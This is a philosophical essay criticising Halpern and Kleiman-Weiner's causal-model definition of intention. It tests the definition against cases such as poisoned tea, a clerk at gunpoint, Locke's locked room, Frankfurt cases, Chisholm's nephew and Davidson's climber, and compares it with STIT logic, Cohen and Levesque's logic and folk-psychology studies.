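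In the action test, the exogenous variable U represents the causes of Suzie's choice, and intervening on that choice does not change U. If U leads her to take Bet 2, the proposition is true, so Bet 2 wins $1 and Bet 1 would have won $10. If U leads her to take Bet 1, the proposition is false, so Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 would have lost $10. Bet 1 is $9 better in both contexts. If Suzie takes Bet 2, which is certain to win her a dollar, the comparison condition therefore fails, and under this test she did not intend to take it.

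The action test gives the wrong result for the one-boxer because it evaluates her act by a rule that she considered and rejected. This objection does not depend heavily on which theory of rational choice is correct, since even a two-boxer who thinks her choice foolish can hardly call it an accident.

The verdict would change if the one-boxer believed that her choice affected the contents of the box. Her causal model would then contain an equation linking the two, and intervening on her choice would give $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. But most philosophers who take one box don't believe this. A modeller could also add at least $1,000 worth of satisfaction for taking one box, but the one-boxer wants the million, not the satisfaction. Using conditional probabilities in the comparison condition would also change the verdict, but then two-boxers would fail the condition, as would the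 woman who went to the doctor.

The remaining option is to evaluate each agent by her own decision rule. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest studying how their definitions work with rules other than maximising expected utility, such as *maximin*, which chooses the act with the best worst case. Using each agent's own rule would also allow for agents who disagree about which rule to follow. Anyone applying the definitions would then have to find out an agent's rule as well as her beliefs and utilities.

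### Whose probabilities count

The definitions of blameworthiness and intention both take an epistemic state as input, and a user can supply any probabilities. For blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner often prefer the probabilities the agent ought to have had. Using those probabilities for intention would give an absurd result in the tea case.

Suppose Ruth's jar stood on a shelf of rat poisons, and a careful person would have given arsenic a probability of 0.9. With that probability and Ruth's utilities, adding the powder has an expected utility of 1 − 1,001 × 0.9 = −899.9, against 0 for leaving it out. The comparison condition fails, so under the definition she did not intend to add the powder. But she added it deliberately, even if she was careless about the jar. With a reasonable person's probabilities, the test would therefore classify a careless act as an involuntary one.

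The same substitution of a careful person's probabilities for Ruth's own improves the account of blame. Ruth thought the guest had no chance of dying whatever she did, so by her own probabilities her degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0. A careful person would have put the chance of death at 0.9 if she added the powder and 0 if she did not. If the two acts were equally burdensome to her, her degree of blameworthiness by those probabilities is 0.9. We can then hold that she meant to add the powder and is heavily to blame for a death she did not foresee.

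Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite experiments by Fiery Cushman (2008) which suggest that people make a similar separation. People's judgments of how *wrong* an act was depend largely on what the agent believed and wanted, while their judgments of how much *punishment* he deserves also depend on what he caused. A reasonable person's epistemic state is hard to specify because people will disagree about what it contains, especially about the utilities, whereas there is a fact about what an agent's own state contains, even if it may be hard to discover.

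The probabilities must also come from a particular time, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner specify only as before the act. The exact time usually makes little difference, but it does in a case that decision theorists call *Death in Damascus*. A man believes that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for him there, and that such predictions are right 99% of the time. He decides to go to Aleppo. Just before he leaves, he is sure that he will go, so he believes there is a 0.99 probability that Death will be in Aleppo. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, going to Aleppo has an expected utility of 0.01 and staying in Damascus has 0.99.

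By those probabilities, he does not intend to go to Aleppo, and if he had firmly decided to stay, he would not have intended to stay either. The comparison condition holds only if we use his probabilities from when he was still evenly undecided, and then it holds for both acts. The problem again comes from holding the probabilities fixed even though the act itself is evidence.

### Adding powder and poisoning tea

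When Ruth stirred the powder into the tea, she also poisoned it. On a widely held view, these are two descriptions of one event. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an act is intentional only *under a description*. For example, a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. He is then sawing a plank intentionally, but not sawing Smith's plank intentionally, even though he is making only one cut.

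A modeller chooses a description of the act when he decides what the values of A stand for, since the action test has no separate place for one. So far A = 1 has meant that Ruth adds the powder. Suppose it means instead that she poisons the tea. Ruth did poison the tea, so the performance condition holds. For the comparison, the modeller has to decide what would follow from poisoning the tea in the settings Ruth considered possible, where the jar holds sugar. Poisoned tea kills the guest wherever the poison comes from, so the equation for death becomes D = A. The sugar still sweetens the tea, so the act has a utility of 1 − 1,000 = −999 and the comparison condition fails. Ruth intended to add the powder but not to poison the tea, as Anscombe's view requires.

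The modeller gets this answer only because he changed the equations along with the label. If he keeps the old equations and just writes "poisons the tea" next to A = 1, the calculation is the same as before and gives the result that Ruth intended to poison her guest's tea. He also has to count poisoning among her options, though she would never have listed it herself, and how to decide which options to include is a separate problem.

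Ward and colleagues handle an error of this kind by drawing two causal diagrams. In their example, taken from the philosophical literature, a driver accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle he wanted to kill. The driver's diagram treats the uncle and the pedestrian as two people, while the true diagram treats them as the same person.

A different difficulty is that the test can count an act as intended under a description that the agent merely knows to be true. Ruth knows that the spoon will clink against the cup. If A = 1 means "makes a clinking noise", the intervention leads to the same sweet tea in every setting she considers possible, so the act still passes. Most of us would say that she knew she would make a noise, not that she meant to. Whenever two descriptions lead to equally good worlds in every setting in K, and the alternatives stay the same, the test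 gives the same result for both. It depends on what the agent believes would follow from an act so described, not on whether the description played any part in her reasons.

This matters in the trolley case. Suppose the agent is certain that the lever works and that a man is on the side track. Then, in every setting he considers possible, he kills the man if and only if he pulls the lever. If each death lowers his utility by 1, the act has a utility of −1 and the alternative −5. With A = 1 standing for "kills the man on the side track", all three conditions hold, so they imply that the agent intended to kill the man. Yet under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition for outcomes, he did not intend the man's death.

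A modeller can avoid the conflict by describing the act narrowly, as pulling a lever or moving a spoon, and giving its results their own variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do this in their trolley model, but they do not state it as a rule or always follow it. When they discuss the driver and his uncle, they apply the test to the act of "running over the pedestrian", which already includes a result.

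## Why the agent must have had a choice

When an agent has only one feasible action, the comparison condition compares that action with itself and is always met. The choice condition rules out such cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend it with the example of a person with epilepsy, who does not intend to have a seizure because she could not have done otherwise. Without the choice condition, the definition would imply that she intended the seizure, however low its utility for her.

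Requiring an act to be better than every other feasible action, rather than at least as good, would not help. If only one action is feasible, it still meets the requirement because there are no others to compare it with. The stricter rule would also misclassify as unintended a shopper's deliberate act of taking one of two identical tins of soup, since neither tin is better than the other.

A modeller could instead add "sits quietly" to the list, with a utility of 0. The comparison condition would then exclude the seizure, but only because the agent dislikes seizures. If this one got her out of an exam she was dreading, it might meet the condition. The longer list would also misrepresent her options, because the values of A are supposed to be actions that the agent can choose among. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner rely on the choice condition again for Donald Davidson's climber, who drops his companion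 out of nervousness, though that case raises other difficulties.

### Handing over money at gunpoint

Suppose a robber points a gun at a bank clerk and demands the money in the till, and the clerk hands it over. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whether the clerk intended to hand it over depends on how we model the set of possible actions.

Suppose the clerk would mildly prefer the bank to keep its money, so losing it has a utility of −1 for her, while being shot dead has −10,000. She thinks the robber will shoot with probability 0.9 if she refuses, and will otherwise run away with nothing. If the modeller thinks she has no real choice, he lists handing over the money as her only feasible action. The choice condition fails, and the act was unintended, like the seizure. If he also lists refusing, its expected utility is

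0.9 × (−10,000) = −9,000,

against −1 for handing over the money. All three conditions hold, so she intended to hand it over.

The agent's beliefs, wants and hand movement are the same whether or not the list of possible actions includes refusing. The modeller determines the test's result in advance by deciding whether refusing was a real option, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no rule for making that decision.

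The longer list seems better. The clerk understands the demand, opens the till and counts out the notes, and she may well think about refusing. Nothing like this happens in a seizure. People may favour the shorter list because they don't want to blame her, but the separate definition of blameworthiness already takes care of that. It multiplies the difference that the act made to the outcome by

(N − extra cost of the alternative) / N,

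where N is a number that the modeller chooses, larger than the cost of any act. A larger N gives costs less weight. Suppose the bank was certain to lose its money if she complied and certain to keep it if she refused. If refusing costs her 9,000 more than complying and N is 10,000, her degree of blameworthiness for the loss is 0.1. So we can excuse her almost entirely without pretending that she couldn't refuse.

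Adding a second option can make an act intended, because the choice condition now holds. Any further option can only change the verdict from intended to unintended, because it might do better than the act. For example, the clerk might also have been able to drop a steel shutter that she knew would protect both her and the money, with a utility of 0.

| Actions on the list | Did she intend to hand over the money? |
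|---|---|
| hand it over | no, the choice condition fails |
| hand it over, refuse | yes (−1 against −9,000) |
| hand it over, refuse, drop the shutter | no (−1 against 0) |

The last verdict is hard to accept. She may have panicked and not thought of the shutter, but she still meant to hand over the money. A modeller could leave out options that the agent overlooked, but the definition does not require this.

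### Convulsions and threats in criminal law

Criminal law treats the seizure and the threat as separate matters. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many US states have adapted, defines an "act" as any bodily movement, voluntary or involuntary. This definition resembles the performance condition, and a seizure satisfies both. But under section 2.01, a person is guilty of an offence only if their conduct includes a voluntary act or the omission of an act they were physically capable of performing. The section excludes from voluntary acts convulsions, reflexes, movements during sleep, conduct under hypnosis, and any other movement that is not a product of the actor's effort or determination.

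Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS 0702 0201*, a commentary on that state's version of the rule, also makes effort and determination the main test of voluntariness. The legal test therefore concerns what produced the movement, whereas the choice condition concerns what else the agent could have done. The clerk's conduct is voluntary under section 2.01 because she made the effort of opening the till, even if she had no alternative. The section requires the ability to act differently only for omissions.

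Section 2.09 of the code gives a defence to someone whom another person coerced by using or threatening unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. The defence does not imply that the coerced person lacked the state of mind that the offence requires. The US Supreme Court made this point about duress in *Dixon v. United States* (2006). The defendant had lied to buy guns while under indictment. She knew that she was lying and breaking the law, but she argued that she could not have had a guilty state of mind because she did not freely choose to commit the crimes. The Court held that duress may excuse such conduct but does not negate the state of mind where an offence requires someone to act knowingly or wilfully.

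The House of Lords took a similar view of intention in *Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland v Lynch* (1975), which concerned a man who said gunmen had forced him to drive them to a killing. According to one of the speeches, if he knew the plan and drove the car on purpose to carry it out, "[h]owever great his reluctance, he would have intended to aid and abet." The House of Lords overruled the decision in 1986 and held that duress is no defence to murder, but whether the driver had the intent is a separate question.

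Ashton (2021) explains in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that, in law, people can directly intend something without finding it desirable, as long as they aim at it. A patient who has a tooth pulled aims to avoid toothache later, even if he dislikes the extraction. The action test also allows for reluctance, because it requires only that an act be at least as good as the alternatives, and all the options may be bad.

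English authority is not uniform, however. In *R v Mark Charles Fisher* (2004), which concerned the offence of having a firearm with intent to commit another crime, the Court of Appeal held that the prosecution had not established the mental element if the defendant formed that intent only because of duress. That agrees with the model in which the clerk has one feasible action. Lord Keith, who was in the minority in *R v Gotts* (1992), a case of attempted murder, doubted that a person under duress has a truly evil intent. His doubt is compatible with the view that such a person intends what he does, because "evil" adds a moral judgment that the action test leaves out.

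Some older language about duress also suggests that the victim of a threat has no choice. In 1933 an Irish court spoke of threats "overpowering" the will. Ireland's Law Reform Commission nevertheless recommended treating duress as an excuse in a 2006 consultation paper. On this view, the person has committed a crime, but it would be unfair to hold her responsible because her choice was so limited. This fits the longer list better because it accepts that she had a choice.

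Courts also consider what else the defendant could have done. In *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), a man had broken into a house with a knife and tried to empty the safe. He said that a violent drug dealer had threatened to harm him and his family, and that an armed man had gone along to make sure he did it. One question the trial judge put to the jury was whether the defendant could have avoided the burglary without harm coming to his family. If the jury was sure that he could, the defence of duress failed. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service for England and Wales cites a later case in which the judge rightly kept the defence from the jury because the defendant could have gone to the police.

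In court, a reasonable escape route deprives the defendant of his excuse. It has almost the opposite effect in the action test, where a better way out on the list makes the act unintended, as the steel shutter did for the clerk. Anyone who treated "unintended" as a reason to be lenient with her would therefore be most lenient in the cases where the law is strict.

### Locke's locked room

In the gunpoint case, the clerk and the modeller can agree about the facts, even though it is unclear which actions belong on the list. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), however, John Locke describes a man who is wrong about his own options. While he is asleep, somebody carries him into a room with a person he longs to see and locks the door. He wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays, not knowing that he can't leave. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that the man stays voluntarily,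 although he is not free to go.

Suppose a man believes he can either stay or leave, but he can actually only stay. Staying has a utility of 10 for him and leaving has a utility of 0. If R(A) contains the actions he believes he can perform, it includes both, and he intended to stay. If R(A) contains only the actions he can actually perform, it includes only staying, so the choice condition fails and he did not intend to stay.

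The definition has only one list of actions, R(A), so it gives no rule for choosing between lists. R(A) is part of the causal model's description, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume for simplicity that all the models in K have the same variables with the same possible values. The agent can therefore be uncertain about what his actions will lead to, but not about which actions are available to him. Locke's case needs one list for the actual model and another for the models that the man considers possible.

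His opposite is a man who enjoys the same company just as much but wrongly believes that he is locked in. The two lists then give these verdicts:

| Case | Counting believed options | Counting real options |
|---|---|---|
| thinks the door is open, but it is locked | intended to stay | did not intend to stay |
| thinks the door is locked, but it is open | did not intend to stay | intended to stay |

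Counting the options the agent believes he has gives the better answer in both rows. The second man is glad to be in the room, but as far as he knows he has nothing to decide, so he doesn't intend to stay there, just as the rest of us don't intend to stay on the Earth. Using believed options also fits the comparison condition, which already relies on the agent's beliefs for everything else.

Hypnosis is a harder case for this proposal. Suppose a woman under hypnosis opens a window when she hears a signal. She likes fresh air and believes she could have left the window shut, but she couldn't have. If we count believed options, she intended to open it, yet the *Model Penal Code* would not even call her act voluntary. Unless the law is wrong about her, no rule about whether to count believed or real options can distinguish her from Locke's man. Both believe they have two options but have only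 one, and both do what they prefer. But he stays because he wants to, while she would have opened the window even if she hated draughts. The action test can't capture this difference because its result doesn't depend on what produced the act.

A modeller can avoid some of these difficulties by describing the actions in a way that doesn't assume they succeed. In the jammed lever example, "pulling" meant heaving on the handle, which the agent could do whether or not the lever worked. Similarly, the man in the locked room can try the door or leave it alone. Both actions are open to him, so one list is enough, and by the test he intended to leave the door alone. The lock becomes an exogenous variable, and staying in the room becomes an outcome, so whether he intended to stay is a question for the other definition.

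This works as long as the agent can at least try to do something else. It even covers Locke's further example of a paralysed man who would rather sit still than move, if we suppose he could try to move his legs.

### Black, Jones and the missing alternative

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The choice condition applies a version of this principle to intention, so his argument could undermine it too.

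In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Jones poisons Smith while Black waits to make Jones shoot Smith if Jones does not poison him. Their model has four variables: JP for Jones poisoning Smith, BP for Black persuading Jones, JS for Jones shooting Smith, and SD for Smith's death. Each is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

BP = 1 − JP

JS = BP

SD = 1 if JP = 1 or JS = 1, and 0 otherwise

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call JP exogenous, but their definitions involve intervening on it, which requires an endogenous variable. The simplest fix is to add an exogenous variable U with JP = U, as in the trolley model.

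When Jones poisons Smith (JP = 1), Black does nothing, Jones fires no shot and Smith dies. If we set JP to 0, Black persuades Jones, who shoots Smith, so Smith dies anyway. The poisoning is still a cause of the death under the Halpern and Pearl definition, which allows us to hold some variables at their actual values. If we set JP to 0 but hold BP (Black's persuasion) at its actual value, 0, Smith lives.

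For the action test, the action variable is JP, and Jones has two feasible actions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it reasonable to assume that his utilities make the poisoning intended. To see what this involves, suppose Smith's death is worth 10 to Jones, poisoning costs him 1 and shooting costs him 3. If Jones thinks that Black would succeed with probability p, the expected utility of poisoning is 9 and that of not poisoning is

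p × (10 − 3) = 7p.

Poisoning is better for every value of p, including 1, so Jones intended to poison Smith even if he was certain that Smith would die anyway. If the two options are equally costly for the purpose of blame, his degree of blameworthiness for the death is 1 − p.

The poisoning could be unintended if Jones preferred to be persuaded. Suppose being able to blame Black afterwards were worth 4 to him. With p at 1, not poisoning would have an expected utility of 11, and if he poisoned Smith anyway, the act would be unintended. So the fact that Smith would die either way does not determine whether Jones intended the poisoning, though what he thinks Black will do can affect the comparison of expected utilities.

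Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also give a version they find more realistic, in which Jones votes for Smith in an election and the army will declare Smith the winner if he loses. Jones can vote for someone else, so he can intend to vote for Smith, even though his vote makes no difference to who takes office.

In both versions the intervener waits until Jones has acted or failed to act, which leaves Jones with an alternative. Frankfurt's own Black steps in earlier. He watches Jones making up his mind, and if he sees that Jones is about to decide against the act, he makes sure that Jones decides on it and carries it out. Let U be 1 if Jones is going to choose the poison by himself and 0 if he is not, and let B be 1 if Black takes over. Then

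B = 1 − U

A = 1 if U = 1 or B = 1, and 0 otherwise,

so A is 1 in both contexts. Jones chooses the poison without any help, and Black only watches.

Jones can no longer choose not to poison Smith, so that option should be removed from the list. The choice condition then fails, so by the definition Jones did not intend to poison Smith. This is hard to believe, because Black does nothing, and Jones thinks and acts exactly as he would have if Black had been absent. Frankfurt used the same reasoning about responsibility.

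The modeller could still keep A = 0 on the list, because the intervention A ← 0 is mathematically possible and overrides Black as well. But then R(A) would no longer contain only what the agent can choose, and the seizure could again count as an intended action for the same reason. A better defence is to count the options that Jones believes he has. If he has never heard of Black, he believes that he can leave the poison alone, so he meets the requirement of having a choice.

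Some philosophers think Jones has an alternative even here, because he could have begun to decide against the poisoning, and Black would then have intervened. John Martin Fischer called such an alternative a "flicker of freedom". A modeller who accepts it can give A the values "poisons Smith unprompted" and "has to be made to poison Smith". But the second hardly counts as one of Jones's feasible actions, because it is something that happens to him.

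### Free will and determinism

A more general worry lies behind Frankfurt's case. If everything that happens follows from earlier causes, and if this means that nobody could ever have done otherwise, then only one action is ever feasible and, under the choice condition, nobody has ever intended anything. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say in a footnote that they ignore this issue and implicitly assume that agents always have choices. Taken literally, this assumption would make the choice condition redundant, so they presumably mean agents in ordinary situations and not people having seizures.

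The causal models are deterministic. Once the context is fixed, A has exactly one value, so in that sense the agent at the trolley lever could not have done otherwise. The choice condition requires only that A has another possible value, which an intervention can assign. One can therefore accept both determinism and the choice condition if "could have done otherwise" means "could have done otherwise if the context had been different". Philosophers who think free choice requires more will want a stronger condition.

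### Two buttons and one trapdoor

The choice condition depends only on the number of options, even if they don't differ in any way that matters. Suppose a captor orders a prisoner to press one of two buttons, both of which open the same trapdoor and make another prisoner fall through it. The modeller decides that the first prisoner has no real chance to refuse, so his only feasible actions are pressing the left button and pressing the right one. Both lead to the fall, which has a utility of −100 for him.

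He presses the left button. He had two feasible actions, and their expected utilities differ by 0, so by the test he intended to press the left button. This is reasonable, because he could have pressed the right one. But the two values of A could instead be "opens the trapdoor with the left button" and "opens the trapdoor with the right button". The calculation is the same, so by the test he intended to open the trapdoor with the left button, although he had no choice about opening it. If the modeller merges the two values into "opens the trapdoor", there is only one feasible action, and the act counts as unintended.

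A modeller who thinks that the clerk at gunpoint has no real choice can use the same trick, listing handing over the money with her left hand and handing it over with her right as separate actions. The choice condition then holds, and so does the comparison condition if she doesn't care which hand she uses. The choice condition is therefore a weak guard against forced acts, because a modeller can meet it by splitting one act in two.

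Requiring the options to lead to different utilities would exclude the shopper who deliberately takes the left of two identical tins. The prisoner lacks control over a particular result, so the condition needs to mention that result.

A branch of logic known as STIT, short for "seeing to it that", has a condition of this kind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention work that uses STIT to study responsibility in groups, but they do not compare its treatment of choice with their own. The relevant version is the *deliberative* one that John Horty and Nuel Belnap set out in 1995. It represents time as a tree, in which several possible histories pass through each moment. At a given moment the agent's options divide these histories into groups, and by choosing an option he limits the future to one group. He sees to it that a statement φ is true if two conditions hold:

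- *Positive condition*: φ is true in every history that his chosen option allows.
- *Negative condition*: φ is false in at least one history that passes through the moment.

The negative condition requires that φ was not already settled. In the two-button case, "the trapdoor opens" is true in every history, so the prisoner does not see to it that the trapdoor opens. He does see to it that he presses the left button, because "he presses the left button" is false in the histories where he presses the right one. If he could also refuse to press either button, and the trapdoor would then stay shut, he would see to both.

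This logic doesn't need a separate rule that an agent must have at least two options. If an agent has only one option, that option allows every history through the moment. The positive condition then requires φ to be true in all of those histories, and the negative condition requires φ to be false in at least one of them. Both conditions can't hold, so the person having a seizure, who has only one option, sees to nothing.

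The choice condition is closely related to the negative condition. Let φ be the statement that the agent performs action a. If each feasible action occurs in some history, φ is false in at least one history exactly when another action is feasible, so the negative condition is equivalent to |R(A)| ≥ 2. The two conditions can differ when φ describes a result, or when the description of the act includes one, as "opens the trapdoor" does.

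Deliberative STIT cannot replace the action test, because it leaves out what the agent believes and wants. It implies that Ruth sees to it that the tea is poisoned, even though she thought the arsenic was sugar. Its negative condition also depends on what is really possible, so it gives the same answer about Locke's man as counting his real options does. He does not see to it that he stays, because the door is locked.

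STIT also gives a different answer about Smith's death. If Black is certain to succeed, Smith dies in every history, so Jones does not see to it that Smith dies, though he does see to it that Smith is poisoned. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions, Jones both caused the death and intended it. He counts as a cause because a causal model can represent what would have happened if Jones had not poisoned Smith and Black had still done nothing. No history in the tree contains that combination, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner criticise STIT because it cannot express such counterfactuals.

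One could still borrow the negative condition for the action test and apply it to the agent's beliefs. Whenever the description of an act includes a result, the agent would have to consider possible at least one setting in which a feasible action avoids that result. The prisoner would then intend to press the left button but not to open the trapdoor, however the modeller divides up the values of A. The man who thinks he can walk out would still intend to stay.

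The amended condition would still be all-or-nothing. If the prisoner believed the right button had a one-in-a-million chance of jamming, the result would no longer be settled, so the condition would hold even though his choice would make almost no difference to whether the trapdoor opened. Ruling out such cases would require a graded measure of the agent's influence over the result.

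## Accidents that suit the agent

Suppose the man at the trolley lever cares only about deaths and effort. Before he has made up his mind, he trips over a cable, falls against the handle and diverts the trolley. If A = 1 stands for moving the handle, all three conditions of the action test hold: he moved it, he could have left it alone, and with the earlier numbers moving it had an expected utility of −1.9, compared with −5 for leaving it alone. By this test he intended to move the handle, although he only tripped.

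An agent can do what he thinks best without doing it for that reason, and none of the three conditions rules this out. The comparison condition excludes an accident only if the agent would have preferred to avoid it. If a man stumbles against the lever, the condition excludes the accident when he could not have brought himself to kill, but not when he was hoping to save the five anyway.

### Chisholm's nephew

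The test seems to handle a case that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described in 1966. A man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and thinking about it agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and accidentally runs over and kills his uncle. His wish to kill his uncle led to the death, but he did not run him over on purpose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that other accounts of intention have had difficulty with this case and that theirs has none.

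Let A be 1 if the car hits the pedestrian and 0 if it misses. Killing his uncle has a utility of 100 for the nephew, killing a stranger has −1,000 and missing has 0. He thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the pedestrian is his uncle. The expected utility of hitting him is

0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × (−1,000) = 0.1 − 999 = −998.9,

which is far below 0, so the comparison condition fails and he did not intend to hit the pedestrian. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same verdict without numbers, by assuming that the pedestrian was extremely unlikely to be the uncle.

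However, this verdict depends on the nephew's ignorance, which has nothing to do with why the car left the road. Suppose that just as he loses control he sees the pedestrian's face and becomes 99% sure that it is his uncle. He is no less agitated and the car skids along the same path. The expected utility of hitting the man is now

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = 99 − 10 = 89.

The driver hit the pedestrian, the list of actions includes missing him, and hitting him had the higher expected utility. By the test, he therefore intended to run his uncle over. With these utilities, the verdict changes once he is about 91% sure that the pedestrian is his uncle, so a clearer look at the man's face is enough to make the skid count as intended.

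The nephew might have steered at his uncle because he recognised him, in which case the test would be right, but it gives the same result if he skidded.

### Davidson's climber

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version of an example by Donald Davidson, a rope connects a climber to a companion who has lost his footing. The climber knows from the start that he can save himself from falling to his death by letting go. The thought upsets him so badly that his hand opens and the companion falls. In Davidson's original, the climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding the other man, and this want unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold. Yet Davidson says that "he never chose to loosen his hold, nor did he do it intentionally".

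Suppose letting go has an expected utility of −40 for the climber, because he would live but lose his companion, and holding on has an expected utility of −100, because both would probably die. If these are his only options, the comparison condition holds by a margin of 60, so he intended to let go.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that he had no alternative by the time he let go, so the choice condition fails, as it does for a seizure. They add that if he had not become upset, he might have intentionally let go at the same moment, because he would then have had other options.

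The same reply would cover the nephew whether or not he recognises his uncle, because a man whose car is out of control can't choose to miss. If losing control leaves only one feasible action, the choice condition excludes both collisions, and the uncle's identity is irrelevant. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the comparison condition for the nephew and the choice condition for the climber, although both men lose control for much the same reason.

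The reply could also be called circular. To exclude "holds on" from the climber's list, the modeller must already know that the hand opened without the climber's control. This is very close to knowing that he didn't let go on purpose, which the test is supposed to determine.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition could be defended on the grounds that all its verdicts depend on the model. But an ordinary dispute about a model concerns something other than intention, such as whether the lever works or who is on the track. Here the dispute is about whether the climber was in control of his hand, and once we have settled that, little about his intention remains to be decided.

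A better defence is that having control is not the same as intending. Someone who absent-mindedly taps his foot could stop at any time, but he may not mean to tap it. The definition could therefore explain intention in terms of control and preference without assuming what it sets out to define. We might also have independent evidence about control, such as a doctor's examination of the climber's hand.

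This answers the charge of circularity, but the same distinction leads to cases that the choice condition cannot exclude. Suppose the climber stays calm, but his attention wanders for a second and his grip slackens. He could have tightened it at any moment, so holding on belongs on the list. Letting go is still better by 60, so according to the test he intended it. The foot-tapper's tapping also counts as intended if he finds it mildly soothing.

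The climber is also a problem for an amendment that helped with Locke's locked room, which was to count the options an agent believes he has. Until his hand opens, the climber believes he can hold on, so he has two believed options and meets the choice condition. Harry Frankfurt's Jones likewise believes he can leave the poison alone, but Black would make him use it. We want to say that Jones intended what he did and that the climber did not. But each believes he has two options and really has one, so we can't distinguish them by counting either believed or real options.

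*Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) uses a related condition in a logic of intention, where an agent can intend something only if she believes she has control over it. This would exclude the nephew once he feels the car slide and no longer thinks he is steering, but not a climber whose hand opens before he notices anything wrong.

### The right kind of cause

A basketball player wants to win and thinks that a foul would help, but then fouls an opponent by accident. Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*, use this example to show why philosophers gave up the view that an act is intentional whenever the agent has a suitable desire and belief. Later theories required the desire and belief to cause an intention to act. The action test resembles the earlier view, with utilities in place of desires and probabilities in place of beliefs.

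Davidson tried to exclude such accidents by requiring that the agent's beliefs and desires cause the act. This works for the man who trips over the cable, and for the basketball player if her wish to win played no part in the collision. It doesn't work for the climber, whose wish to be rid of the weight unnerves him and so causes his hand to open. Philosophers call such a route from a desire to an act a *deviant causal chain*. The nephew's case contains one too, since his wish to kill his uncle agitates him and the agitation makes him crash.

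Davidson therefore specified that the desire and belief must cause the act "in the right way". As Quillien and German point out, he had no theory of what the right way is, and he thought that finding one would require empirical discoveries about how the mind works. His account is right about the climber only because it leaves this part open. Still, it shows that the action test lacks any condition on how the act came about.

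### Commitment in Cohen and Levesque's logic

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, take a different approach. Their paper specifies when an agent may drop a goal, and their definition of intention builds on this. INTEND₁, their operator for intending an action, is the one that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the analogue of the action test. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, gives its definition for an agent x and an action a:

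(INTEND₁ x a) ≡ (P-GOAL x [DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a])

In the formula, HAPPENS a means that a comes next, and BEL x means that x believes it. The question mark turns this belief into a check that takes no time, and the semicolon means "and then". DONE x means that x has just carried out the sequence. So the expression in square brackets means that x has just done a, immediately after believing that a was about to happen.

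P-GOAL stands for a *persistent goal*, and this is where commitment comes in. An agent has a persistent goal that p if

- she has the goal that p will be true later,
- she believes that p is not true now, and
- she will not drop the goal before she believes either that p has come true or that it never will.

An agent therefore intends a if she is committed, in this sense, to having done a knowingly. The climber wants to be rid of the weight, but he is not committed to letting go. He has not settled on doing so, and he could stop wanting to be rid of the weight at any moment without believing that he had succeeded or that success was impossible. The nephew is committed to killing his uncle, but not to running over a pedestrian on the way. The definition is correct in both cases, even if the nephew recognises his uncle.

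The belief requirement rules out some other accidents. Suppose the climber has resolved to let go on a count of three, but at "one" his hand opens without warning. He did not believe he was about to let go, so he has not done what he was committed to doing. But suppose he feels his grip failing just before it goes. He then believes he is about to let go, and a moment later he does. The sequence in the formula has occurred and he has achieved his goal, even though his nerves opened his hand.

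INTEND₁ doesn't solve this case because it requires only that the belief come before the act, not that the belief or the commitment cause the act. Creel notes that the logic contains no causal links between actions and the facts that follow, only facts that hold at different times in different possible histories.

Creel reports an objection by Munindar Singh, who imagines having the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, a German politician, should stand on top of Mount Everest. Suppose Singh never comes to believe that this is impossible, and would believe Kohl was there only if it were true. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps such a goal forever, so Singh must eventually drop it. He can do that only when he believes that Kohl has reached the top, and by assumption that belief would be true. So Kohl will climb Everest, even if neither man tries to make it happen.

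Singh also found that an agent cannot intend to repeat an action she has just completed, because a persistent goal must be something she believes is not yet true. A farmer who has just raised alfalfa could not intend to raise it again next season. Creel avoids this by pairing each intended action with a result it has not yet brought about. The action test does not have this problem because it applies to each act separately.

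### Awareness and skill in ordinary judgements

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe studied how people without philosophical training use the word "intentionally". In the first of their 1997 studies, participants rated how intentional various behaviours were. They agreed equally well whether or not they had received a definition of "intentional", with an agreement coefficient of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Quillien and German later reused 19 of the descriptions, including "Anne was sweating" and "Anne stole a pound of peaches".

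Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated this study twice, with 46 and then 817 participants. They again found high agreement, and no evidence that supplying a definition changed the ratings. This suggests that people share a fairly stable concept that a formal definition can be tested against.

In a second study, Malle and Knobe asked students to write down what it means to do something intentionally. The students mentioned desire, belief, intention and awareness of what one is doing. The action test includes versions of desire and belief, but not of intention or awareness. Requiring awareness would exclude a climber whose hand opens before he notices, but not one who watches in horror as it opens.

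When Malle and Knobe's participants judged particular cases, they also required skill. The Psychologist gives the example of someone who badly wants to win the lottery and does. We do not normally say that she won intentionally. Quillien and German describe a later experiment by Knobe in which Jake has to hit the bull's-eye to win a rifle contest. He is a poor shot and his hand slips on the barrel, but the bullet hits the bull's-eye anyway. Only 28% of participants said that he hit it intentionally, compared with 79% when Jake was an expert and fired a perfect shot.

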